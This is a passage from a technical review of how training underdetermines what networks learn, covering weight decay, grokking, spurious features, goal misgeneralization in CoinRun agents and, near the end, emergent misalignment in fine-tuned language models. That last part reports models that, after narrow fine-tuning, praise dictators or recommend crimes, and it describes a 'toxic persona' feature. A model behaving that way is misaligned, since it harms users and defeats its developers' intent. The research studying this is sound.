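The first-symbol models apply a rule to unfamiliar strings that they do not apply to familiar ones. The researchers hypothesize that the rule survives from early training in a "vestigial circuit", a part of the network that later learning suppresses on familiar strings only. Weight decay would then remove this circuit, since it no longer reduces the training loss. In support, many one-layer models that ended up counting had earlier had about 55% accuracy on the test strings. The researchers had saved copies of the models at only a few points in training, but the copies with this accuracy almost always followed the first symbol. Nobody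 has isolated the circuit, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

Besides removing leftovers, decay encouraged an attention pattern that accompanied the nesting rule but interfered with it. Some attention heads tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. One type of these heads was more common in models trained with decay, and models that had it usually favoured the nesting rule. But when the researchers made all attention uniform, these models followed the rule more closely.

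### Unseen combinations of known steps

Both rules for brackets are short, but in the task used in Ali (2026), *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, the alternative to the intended rule is a lookup table. The task has 16 symbols, called keys, and eight operations, each of which rearranges the keys in its own fixed, random way. Each input is a key and two operations, and the answer is the key that results from applying the operations in order. If operation A turns key 3 into key 7 and operation B turns key 7 into key 12, the answer to "3, A, B" is 12.

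The eight operations form 64 ordered pairs. Ali trained on 45 of them, each with every key, and tested on the other 19. All eight operations occur in training, so a network that learns them separately and chains them will also be right on unseen pairs. A network that stores a separate table for each training pair fits the training data just as well but has no table for the unseen pairs.

Ali trained two-layer transformers for 20,000 steps, with three seeds for most settings. Some runs used weight decay throughout, and others used it for only a quarter of training, at four times the strength.

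| When decay was on | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| Never | 15.1% |
| All 20,000 steps | 91.2% |
| Steps 0 to 5,000 | 15.1% |
| Steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 93.1% |
| Steps 15,000 to 20,000 | 73.5% |

In this task, decay made the difference between failure and success, and its benefit outlasted it. The networks with decay only in the second quarter of training still scored 93.1% after 10,000 further steps without it. (Ali's introduction describes the last period as no better than none, which the 73.5% in the results contradicts.)

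Weight decay also had to be the right strength to help. In a separate set of runs with constant decay and eight seeds per setting, accuracy on unseen pairs was 13.7% without decay, 68.1% at a decay of 0.0003 and 92.5% at 0.001, but fell to 28.1% at 0.003 and 10.5% at 0.01. Comparing only the runs without decay and those at 0.01 would have suggested that decay makes no difference.

Depth changed the result again. In a four-layer transformer with otherwise identical settings, constant decay raised accuracy only from 11% to 15%, while decay in one of the middle periods raised it to around 50%. Ali did not retune the decay strength for four layers in this comparison, so a different strength of constant decay might have done better.

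Three seeds are also few for results this variable. When Ali repeated the two-layer runs with constant decay to compare optimizers, they averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Under plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum, constant decay reached 52% and decay in the second quarter reached 99%.

According to Ali, the timing matters because memorized tables form quickly, while the mechanism that chains operations forms slowly, especially from small starting weights. Decay applied after the tables form but before the slower mechanism does shrinks the tables, which leaves errors for that mechanism to correct. Decay applied before the tables form shrinks everything alike and has no effect on the outcome.

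This account fits the success of the middle periods but not the failure of the first. Ali estimates that the tables form within 200 to 500 steps, but the first period lasted until step 5,000, so decay was on for thousands of steps when it should have worked. Moving the period 400 steps later raised accuracy from 15.1% to 92.8%, although the two periods share 4,600 steps. Decay in the first 400 steps can't be harmful in itself either, since the runs with constant decay included those steps.

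Another problem is that the "reasoning" part of the mathematical model behind the account cannot rearrange the keys differently for different pairs of operations, which the task requires. It multiplies one shared matrix by a single number for each pair, so it can only make the output for one pair larger or smaller than for another.

The large size of the measured effect is also puzzling. Under the update rule that Ali gives, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay. With a learning rate of 0.003 and a decay of 0.001, this shrinks the weight by only about 6% over 20,000 steps. Either the outcome is very sensitive to this small shrinkage, or the code applied a stronger decay than the formula describes.

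Weight decay cannot help if training never reaches the general solution. Ali also tried a benchmark of simple commands in which "jump" appears in training only by itself, while the test includes commands such as "jump twice". No weight decay schedule produced a single fully correct answer.

### Grokking

The idea that weight decay moves a network from memorizing to following a rule comes largely from research on grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues discovered grokking in 2022 in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. A network can get every training sum right but most others wrong, then get nearly all of them right after much more training.

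Varma and colleagues proposed the circuit-efficiency account in 2023. It assumes that a network can contain two circuits, one that memorizes the training examples and one that computes the rule. Both can produce the correct output. The rule circuit is more efficient, meaning it needs smaller weights for an output of the same strength, but the network learns it more slowly.

The memorizing circuit forms first and brings the training loss close to zero. Weight decay keeps shrinking both circuits, which raises the loss slightly, and gradient updates keep rebuilding the lost output. Because the rule circuit adds more output for the same increase in the weight penalty, it gradually produces a larger share of the output, until the network no longer needs the memorized answers.

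The account also predicts that weight decay will favour memorizing when there are few examples and learning the rule when there are many. Marty and colleagues describe the same trade-off, but with description length in place of the size of the weights.

However, networks can generalize on these tasks without weight decay. Hwang and Park (*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, 2026) trained a two-layer fully connected network on modular addition without it and reached perfect test accuracy. Some earlier work found the same. Their training set contained 80% of all sums, which makes the task easier. If the split was random, about four in five of the held-out sums also appeared in training with the two numbers swapped.

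The result does not rule out a role for efficiency, because gradient descent on a logistic loss can favor small weights for a given margin even without decay. An efficient circuit could therefore come to dominate without an explicit penalty, though more slowly.

Hwang and Park instead attribute generalization to learning the symmetries of the task, such as the fact that *x* + *y* equals *y* + *x* when the task is addition. They measured how much a network's predictions differed between inputs related by a symmetry. In 20 runs per task, the networks reached perfect test accuracy once this difference had fallen below a certain level. They give weight decay a supporting role, mainly simplifying the network's internal representation afterwards.

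The measurements alone are weak evidence about causes. A network that gets every sum right must treat *x* + *y* and *y* + *x* alike, so the difference would be small after generalization, whatever caused the generalization. Hwang and Park also found that networks generalize earlier when training methods encourage the symmetries, which is more direct support.

Ali also tested the timing of decay on modular addition, training on 40% of the sums. With constant decay, the network reached 95% test accuracy after about 700 steps. With decay only between 10% and 60% of the way through training, it took about 3,500. The later start may explain some of this delay. Both versions ended close to 100%, so here too the network still generalized after decay was removed.

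Most of these tests do not measure robustness to a changed source. Ali's version keeps the remainder after division by 67, which gives 4,489 possible sums. The network trains on some of these and is tested on the rest, so the held-out sums come from the same source as the training sums, and no feature changes its relation to the answer. Grokking therefore shows that decay can help a network replace memorized answers with a rule, but not which rule decay favours when two fit the training data.

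The bracket experiment is a closer parallel because its test strings come from a different source than its training strings. Models that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after their accuracy on familiar strings had levelled off. Their held-out accuracy did not reflect the change, because counting and nesting give the same answers on familiar strings.

### Text longer than the training text

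Longer training can also make a network worse on unfamiliar inputs, and weight decay can speed up the decline. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found this in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* when they tested language models on texts longer than any in the training data. They trained transformers with 400 million weights on 40 billion tokens, in passages of about 2,000 tokens, with three runs at a weight decay of 0.1 and three at zero.

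RULER is a set of tasks that require finding and using information in long texts. At lengths of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the best run with weight decay peaked between 12,000 and 28,000 steps and then got worse. The best run without decay peaked at 44,000 steps with a score 55% higher, but by the end of training, at about 80,000 steps, its score had dropped to almost half of that peak. Removing decay therefore delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. By the end, the models with decay failed almost as soon as a text was twice the training length.

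The result was similar for Mamba2, an architecture that processes text with a fixed-size memory instead of standard attention. Vasylenko and colleagues trained versions with 85 million weights on passages of about 1,000 tokens, then tested them on finding a planted piece of information in a text. At twice the training length, the models scored 30.5 with decay and 50.6 without it. But decay also hurt at the training length, where they scored 72.3 with it and 91.2 without it, so the harm was not specific to longer texts. In a separate copying task with five seeds, Mamba2 models trained on sequences of 50 to 100 tokens copied 33.1% of 150-token sequences perfectly with decay and 42.7% without it.

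Another regularizer had the opposite effect, provided that it was in the right place. Dropout, which switches off each value in a layer with probability *p* during training, also divides the remaining values by 1 − *p* to keep the average the same. Transformers usually apply it just before a layer's output joins the main signal, which then passes through a normalization step. Although dropout preserves the average, it increases the typical size of the values, and normalization divides by that size. The average signal that reaches the next layer is therefore smaller in training than in use, by a factor of about

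$$c = \left(1 + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\kappa\right)^{-1/2}$$

where κ is the mean square of the values subject to dropout divided by the mean square of the whole signal. If *p* is 0.3 and κ is 0.5, *c* is about 0.91, so the next layer trains on a signal that is 9% too weak. Applying dropout after the normalization step, just before the next layer's weights, removes this mismatch in the average. It still makes the signal more variable than it will be in use, and Vasylenko and colleagues designed a variance-preserving version that corrects most of this as well.

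They tested all of these on SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights trained on passages of about 4,000 tokens. They limited most of its attention layers to a sliding window of nearby tokens and trained it on another billion tokens, in passages of the same length. The table gives its RULER scores with a dropout probability of 0.3.

| Further training | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
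|---|---|---|---|---|
| With decay | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without decay | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dropout before normalization | 76.1 | 22.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalization | 74.1 | 50.6 | 40.2 | 25.5 |
| Variance-preserving dropout | 77.8 | 54.3 | 44.1 | 27.4 |

Correctly placed dropout helped far beyond the training length but lowered scores within it by six to nine points. A smaller dropout probability reduced scores less but also helped less at the longest lengths.

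The test behind the first two rows could hardly have detected an effect of decay, so those rows are weak evidence that decay is harmless. The further training lasted about 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00002, so a decay of 0.1 shrank the weights by only about 0.2%. In the 400-million-weight models, the same decay acted for almost 80,000 steps, with a learning rate 30 times higher for most of training. A weight that received no gradient in those models would have lost more than 95% of its size.

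The mismatch in the signal explains why one placement of dropout works better than another, but not why dropout helps at all. A network trained without dropout has no mismatch and still does worse than one with correctly placed dropout. Vasylenko and colleagues describe the underlying problem as overfitting to the training length, by analogy with ordinary overfitting. Averaging several saved versions of a model also helped moderately, which fits this description. But the description does not explain what the network learns that stops working on longer texts, or why shrinking the weights would make it learn this sooner.

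### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in the alternatives to the intended rule. In Ali's task and in modular addition, the main alternative is a set of memorized answers. Memorizing needs more weight as the number of examples grows, so penalizing large weights can favour the rule. In the bracket task, counting and nesting can both cover any number of strings, and neither obviously needs less weight. Decay still has a consistent effect at each depth, but nothing makes that effect favour the rule the designer wants.

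Failure on longer texts may not depend on which of two rules a network learned. The network could use the right information and still fail because the extra length gives its internal signals values that never occurred in training. If so, the size of the weights could matter for reasons unrelated to memorization.

The studies also differ in model size, training time, optimizer and strength of decay, so the type of task is not the only possible explanation. On a single task, Ali found that tripling the decay or adding two layers removed most of the benefit.

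The explanation can be tested directly, at least for the brackets. Ge and colleagues, whose work the previous section described, forced networks to follow alternative rules and compared the sums of their squared weights. The same could be done with transformers trained to count and transformers trained to nest. If nesting needs smaller weights than counting in two-layer transformers but larger weights in three-layer ones, the size of the weights would explain why decay favours different rules at different depths. If not, decay must be changing how training proceeds, for example by altering the effective learning rate or by removing early circuits before later ones can build on them.

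## Explanations other than the choice of a spurious feature

A network that classifies images in the Waterbirds dataset by their background may never have learned to recognize the birds, or it may recognize them well but give the background more weight. Both kinds of network make the same mistakes on birds with unusual backgrounds, but an engineer could fix the second kind just by reweighting the features it already computes.

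### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested which of these happens. Their method treats a classifier as two parts. The layers before the last turn an image into a list of numbers (2,048 in a ResNet-50), and the last layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class.

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data.
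2. Freeze every layer except the last, and discard the last.
3. Run the frozen layers on a small set of held-out examples in which all groups have the same size, so that the background no longer predicts the label.
4. Fit a new last layer to the resulting numbers by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

For Waterbirds, about 500 balanced images were enough. The new layer can only use information that the frozen layers already compute. In the table, each group counts toward the average in proportion to its share of the training set.

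| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average falls because the background is useful on the training source, and the new layer gives up some of that advantage.

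In a second test, which needs no refitting, Kirichenko and colleagues pasted the test birds onto a plain grey background. A network trained on the standard Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. They also found that the score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the bird contributes 1 towards the right class and an unusual background contributes 2 towards the wrong one, the network misclassifies the image, but it classifies the same bird correctly on grey.

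Methods that use group labels during training seem to work mostly by changing this weighting. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training on Waterbirds with one such method. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with the other method, but after the last layer was refitted, it was 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively.

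Weight decay also affects how a network weights its features more than it affects the features themselves. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised decay from 0.001 to 0.01 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 24.1%, but refitting the last layer raised it to 88.0%. Without data augmentation, the same change lowered worst-group accuracy before refitting only from 73.4% to 66.4%. On CelebA, by contrast, Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting, about five points below the best setting, but the highest after it.

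### Where the correction comes from

Some earlier work reported that refitting the last layer helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. If so, refitting could correct a network's reliance on a spurious feature without new information about which feature is core. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, at first suspected that the implicit bias of gradient descent explained the improvement. This bias should turn the new last layer towards the maximum-margin direction, which might make it depend less on the background.

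Their measurements did not support this. After ten times the usual number of steps, the weights had still not converged to the maximum-margin direction. The smallest margin within a group was also a poor predictor of test accuracy on that group, with a correlation of at most 0.53 and often close to zero.

Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the original training data and the refitting data. Refitting gave a significant gain only when the refitting data were better balanced than the original data. Ordinary training on data with a given ratio also did about as well as refitting on data with the same ratio.

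They traced the earlier gains to less obvious improvements in group balance. One method gave more weight to held-out examples that the original network got wrong, many of which belong to minority groups. Another used validation images from Waterbirds, which are better balanced than the training images. A network can therefore contain the core feature without anything to indicate that it is the one to use. The balanced data provided that indication, as we would expect from the two-worlds argument.

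### When the core feature is missing

These results seem to conflict with the experiments of Shah and colleagues, in which networks did not use complex features at all. Pretraining, minority examples and the difficulty of the core feature each explain part of the difference.

The effect of pretraining is clearest on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of three kinds of ResNet-50 and measured worst-group accuracy:

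| Training of the frozen layers | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

The network had most of what it needed to recognize the birds before it was trained on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues found the same with a larger network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, whose classes include many of the same kinds of bird. It scored 94.0% when its frozen layers had not been trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% when they had. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features.

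Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on Waterbirds without its minority examples, so the data were fully ambiguous. Refitting raised its worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. But refitting on ImageNet features alone gives 88.7%, so training on the ambiguous data may have added very little, though the two refits used different images.

Networks do not always need pretraining to learn the core feature, as CelebA shows, and the feature need not be simple. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small ResNets from random weights on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half was always a zero or a one, and the bottom half, which determined the label, was another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a refitted last layer could classify the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on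 bottom halves alone. The networks had therefore learned the core feature even when only 1% of the training images were minority examples.

When the top half matched the label in every image, worst-group accuracy before refitting was zero, as Shah and colleagues had found. To check what these networks had learned, Kirichenko and colleagues trained control networks on the top halves alone and then refitted their last layers on complete images. The controls' earlier layers had never been trained on a bottom half, but the controls still reached 92.5% with the second digit, 92.1% with clothing and 61.4% with vehicles. The networks trained on fully ambiguous images beat the controls only with the second digit, where they reached 99%. For clothing and vehicles, the experiment therefore gives no evidence that training on ambiguous images taught the networks anything about the core feature.

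The control also shows that a good score after refitting doesn't prove that the network learned the core feature during training. Features learned for one purpose can be useful for another, especially with images as simple as handwritten digits.

A minority of contradicting examples doesn't always solve the problem either. In the slab datasets, networks ignored the slab features even when the linear feature was less accurate. The randomization test doesn't rule out that the network contains slab information it doesn't use. But in Shah and colleagues' theorem, the weights on the slab features hardly change during training, so a new last layer would have little to recover.

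Vasudeva and colleagues refitted their networks on images of digits above vehicles, in which the digit matched the vehicle 99% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was still far below the near-optimal result that Kirichenko and colleagues got on similar images. Length of training could be one reason, since Kirichenko and colleagues made 500 passes through the data. Qiu and colleagues found that a spurious feature can substantially slow the learning of the core feature even when the spurious feature is only slightly simpler, so a short run may end before the network learns the core feature.

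In the theoretical model of *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training is guaranteed to produce features good enough for refitting only if the core feature is, roughly, less noisy than the spurious one.

For texture bias, refitting the last layer achieves only part of what full training can. In the cue-conflict test, which uses images whose shape and texture indicate different classes, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the network's last layer on images whose original texture had been replaced. Training every layer on such images gives 81.4%.

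### Features unrelated to the label

In all these experiments, the harmful feature predicted the label in training. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for networks to fail without any such correlation. Background features carry no information about the label, but a network learns them anyway because they are present while it learns the core features. When the background changes, the network's response to the core features changes too.

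A network with two ReLU units is enough to show the problem. Suppose the core feature *c* is 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, while the background *b* is 0.5 in both. With r standing for the ReLU operation, the function

$$f = r(c+b) - r(-c+b)$$

gives the correct outputs, 1 and −1. The first unit responds only to the positive class and the second only to the negative class, but both also respond to the background. The table shows what happens when the background changes.

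| Background *b* | Output, positive class | Output, negative class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 (training) | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| −0.5 or lower | 0 | 0 |

Once the background falls to −0.5, both units are off and the network can no longer distinguish the classes, although the core feature hasn't changed. The function 2r(c) − 2r(−c) fits the training data equally well and doesn't depend on the background.

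Training tends towards the first kind of function because of when the units are on. Zhang and colleagues use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *yf*), under which every example with *yf* below 1 pushes on the weights with the same strength. For a unit that raises the output, the push on the weight for background feature *j* is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{unit is on}\} \cdot z_j\,\right]$$

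where *y* is the label, 1 or −1, and z_j is the strength of that background feature. In the two-unit example, a positive image pushes the weights on (*c*, *b*) by (0.5, 0.5), and a negative image pushes them by (0.5, −0.5). If the unit is on for both classes, the background pushes cancel and only the core weight grows. But as the core weight grows, the unit responds more to positive images and less to negative ones, until it is off for nearly all the negative ones. Only the push of (0.5, 0.5) then remains, and the background weight grows as well.

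Zhang and colleagues proved that this happens in two-layer ReLU networks with many core and background features, even with weight decay. The strengths of the background features are independent of the label. They range from 0 to 1 in training and from −1 to 0 at test time. The loss on the training source approaches zero, while the loss on the new source stays large. With linear units instead of ReLU units, the pushes cancel throughout training and the background weights stay close to zero. In simulations, the effect also appeared with other activation functions and with adaptive optimizers.

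The theorem is narrower than "fails to generalize" may suggest, because it concerns the hinge loss, which can be high even when the predicted label is right, as in the row of the table where *b* is 0. The mechanism also seems to need background features whose average in training is not zero, since otherwise the pushes from a single class would already cancel on average. The direction of the change matters too, since a stronger background does no harm in the two-unit example. This may be why brightening a line unrelated to the label did not affect accuracy in the control experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues. A fainter line would have been a better test of contamination.

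Contamination is still an effect of inductive bias, but the background in this model is not a spurious feature, because it is unrelated to the label in both settings. Removing correlations between background and label from the training data would therefore not prevent the failure.

### A student with a robust teacher

Zhang and colleagues arrived at this theory through an experiment with pretrained networks that do well out of distribution, such as CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. For each of these teacher networks, they trained a student with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the list of numbers that the teacher computed for each training image. They then fitted a linear classifier on top of both teacher and student, using the same in-distribution images, and tested them.

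In distribution, the students did about as well as their teachers. But on five out-of-distribution test sets based on ImageNet, they closed only about half the gap between ordinary networks and the teachers, after adjusting for in-distribution accuracy. They did even worse on wildlife photographs and on DomainNet, which contains pictures in different styles.

Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this gap, because any correlations in the teacher's representation should affect teacher and student alike. This doesn't follow, because the student matched its teacher only on the training images. If cows always stand on grass in those images, a student can predict the teacher's output for "cow" partly from the grass, even if the teacher computes it from the animal. The student's task is then underspecified in the same way as ordinary classification.

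The units provide more direct evidence of contamination in deep networks. After training, most units in the students responded strongly to only a few classes, as the theory requires, and they were less selective on out-of-distribution images. When Zhang and colleagues added red borders, unrelated to the label, to small photographs, the colours in visualizations of the learned features changed. These observations fit the theory, but they do not measure how much of the accuracy loss is due to contamination.

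### Varied training data

The students had the same architecture as their teachers and a good target to learn from, but they were trained on far fewer kinds of images, so the gap could come from the data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) examines this explanation for CLIP itself and rules out the size of the training set, the use of language and the training objective as main causes of its robustness. Changing the source of the training images from captioned ImageNet photographs to a broader collection called YFCC had a substantial effect.

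One objection is that a large enough collection may contain images like those in the test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhang and colleagues, removed such images from the pretraining data and found that CLIP remained robust. Varied data therefore seems to help even when it doesn't include the test conditions.

Later work qualifies the 2022 finding that language and the training objective hardly matter. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data* (2024) studied training data in which a few classes have many examples and most have few. CLIP's predictions depended less on these frequencies when its captions were more descriptive. Even when the captions were made from class names alone, CLIP's predictions depended less on frequency than an ordinary classifier's did. Training the classifier on only a sample of the class names reproduced this advantage, so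 part of it comes from how the task is set up. Robustness to rare classes differs from robustness to a new source of images, however, so the 2022 finding may still hold for the latter. None of these experiments covers image-text models released since 2024.

Varied data rule out functions that would fit a narrower set, such as one that recognizes cows by grass, but the network's bias still determines which of the remaining functions it learns. Pretraining on more sources also widens the range of data that resemble the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues note that pretrained models can still lose accuracy outside that range. They conjecture that a model with varied pretraining still represents unrelated features, but in a way that keeps them from interfering with the core ones. They have only preliminary evidence for this so far.

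### Infrared images of tissue

Scientific images are useful for testing these explanations because pretraining on everyday photographs may not supply the right features. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) photographed slices of prostate tissue in ten infrared bands, then stained the same slices with the usual dyes and photographed them in colour. They trained ResNet-50s from random weights to detect tumours in small tiles of these images, and tested them on patients not in the training set. They also trained a network to translate infrared images into "virtual" stained ones.

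| Input | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stained tissue | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Infrared | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Virtual stain made from infrared | 89.5% | 83.2% |

Every tissue measurement in the virtual stains is also in the infrared images, so missing information can't explain the lower infrared result. But the translation network learned from real stained images, which gave it more guidance than tumour labels alone.

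The infrared networks gained almost nothing from spatial detail. When Oh and colleagues reduced each infrared image to its average spectrum and retrained, test accuracy changed by less than half a point. The same treatment lowered the accuracy of the networks trained on stained images by more than 20 points. The average spectrum alone was enough to classify 82.6% of the training tiles and 76.0% of the test tiles. Oh and colleagues argue that this easy cue left the networks with little pressure to learn the shapes and textures needed to classify the remaining tiles.

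The spectrum predicted tumours in new patients almost as well as in the old ones, so it is not a spurious feature. The network did worse because it failed to use other helpful features alongside the spectrum. It seems more likely that the network failed to learn these features than that it learned them but weighted them badly. The layers of the infrared networks computed similar things, and their first-layer filters responded less to fine detail. Refitting the last layer on tiles that the spectrum misclassifies would test this more directly.

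Changing the architecture or the training method helped only a little. Three newer architectures scored between 77.3% and 78.9%, and the best of 16 changes to training, most of them designed to reduce overfitting or reliance on shortcuts, reached 80.4%. The margins of error were five to nine points, so differences of a few points mean little. Compressing the ten bands into three lowered accuracy, so the number of channels was not the cause. The highest accuracy, 84.7%, came from a network that received the virtual stain along with the infrared image, which gave it the same measurements again in a form easier to learn from.

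## Which behaviour agents and language models learn from ambiguous training

Training doesn't always determine how a system will act in a new situation, just as it doesn't always determine how a classifier will label a new input. In reinforcement learning, a network acts in an environment, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called a policy. If two policies earn the same reward in every training situation, inductive bias or chance determines which one the network follows in a new situation.

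### A coin at the end of the level

An early demonstration used CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The agent's only reward is 10 for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on automatically generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Going to the coin and going to the right-hand end therefore earned the same reward, which made the training data fully ambiguous between the two.

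After training, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in each level. The agents still avoided hazards, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but acts as if it had a different objective from the one training rewarded. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

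An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid hazards.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and randomizing more levels reduced it further. The randomized levels act as minority examples. When they make up 2% of training, an agent that always runs to the end would lose only about 0.9% of its total reward if it missed the coin in 45% of them, yet this was enough to change what the agents learned.

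How much the goal's location must vary during training depends on the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could also find coins elsewhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on its location until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

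In another maze, the reward during training was always a yellow diagonal line. When the test maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Scimeca and colleagues found the same preference for colour over shape in image classifiers.

### What the agents had learned

The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the final wall, the agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall.

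The experiment therefore doesn't show that the agent had a single, coherent goal. The formal definition of goal misgeneralization is also about behaviour. It compares how well two kinds of explanation predict the agent's path τ through the environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum covers reward functions *R* that the agent might be pursuing, and the second covers fixed policies *d* with no objective, with each *R* and *d* weighted by a prior probability η. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward but the reward functions predict its paths better on average than the fixed policies do. Langosco and colleagues calculated these sums only for a small grid world in which the possible goals were its squares. In CoinRun, an agent that simply moves right could produce the same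 runs as one that aims to reach the right-hand side.

They suggest that agents tend to learn substitutes for the intended objective that are simpler or provide more frequent feedback. This is plausible for CoinRun, where moving right is useful from the first step, but they did not test which of the two properties mattered.

### Emergent misalignment

A similar question arises for language models in fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws, which the answers never mentioned. Afterwards, the models also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

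A narrow policy of writing insecure code and a broad policy of acting maliciously can both produce these training answers. The examples contain only programming requests, so they do not determine what the model should do on other kinds of requests.

According to the summary in Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The misalignment largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same code as material for a security course.

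Most of this research uses another language model to score answers from 0 to 100. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the rate of misaligned answers depends on the scoring model, the threshold and the questions, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways.

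Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also found it after training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, but not after training on correct advice. It also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers. A reward is a single number and gives the model much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

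The researchers looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate directions. One direction, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment.

### A narrow solution for comparison

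Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated why fine-tuning produces the general solution when a narrow one would also fit. They first made datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations, which induce the effect more reliably than insecure code. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), they then trained models that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. To do this, they added a penalty to the training loss:

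$$L_{\text{medical}}(\theta) + \beta D(\theta,\theta_0)$$

The first term is the loss on the bad medical advice. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's answers outside medicine differ from those of the original model θ₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training with the penalty produced the narrow policy, so the model can represent it, even though ordinary fine-tuning doesn't select it.

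The general solution was more efficient than the other solution, meaning that it reached a lower training loss with an update of the same norm. It was also more stable, because perturbing the learned weights raised its loss less.

The two-feature model from the section on weight decay shows how pretraining could cause this difference in efficiency. Suppose fine-tuning can change a model through two internal directions. One affects only medical answers, with strength 1, and the other affects answers on every subject, with strength 3. If their weights are *a* and *b*, medical answers shift by a + 3b and other answers by 3b. Training requires the medical shift to be 1.

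| Update | Weights (*a*, *b*) | Norm | Medical shift | Shift elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
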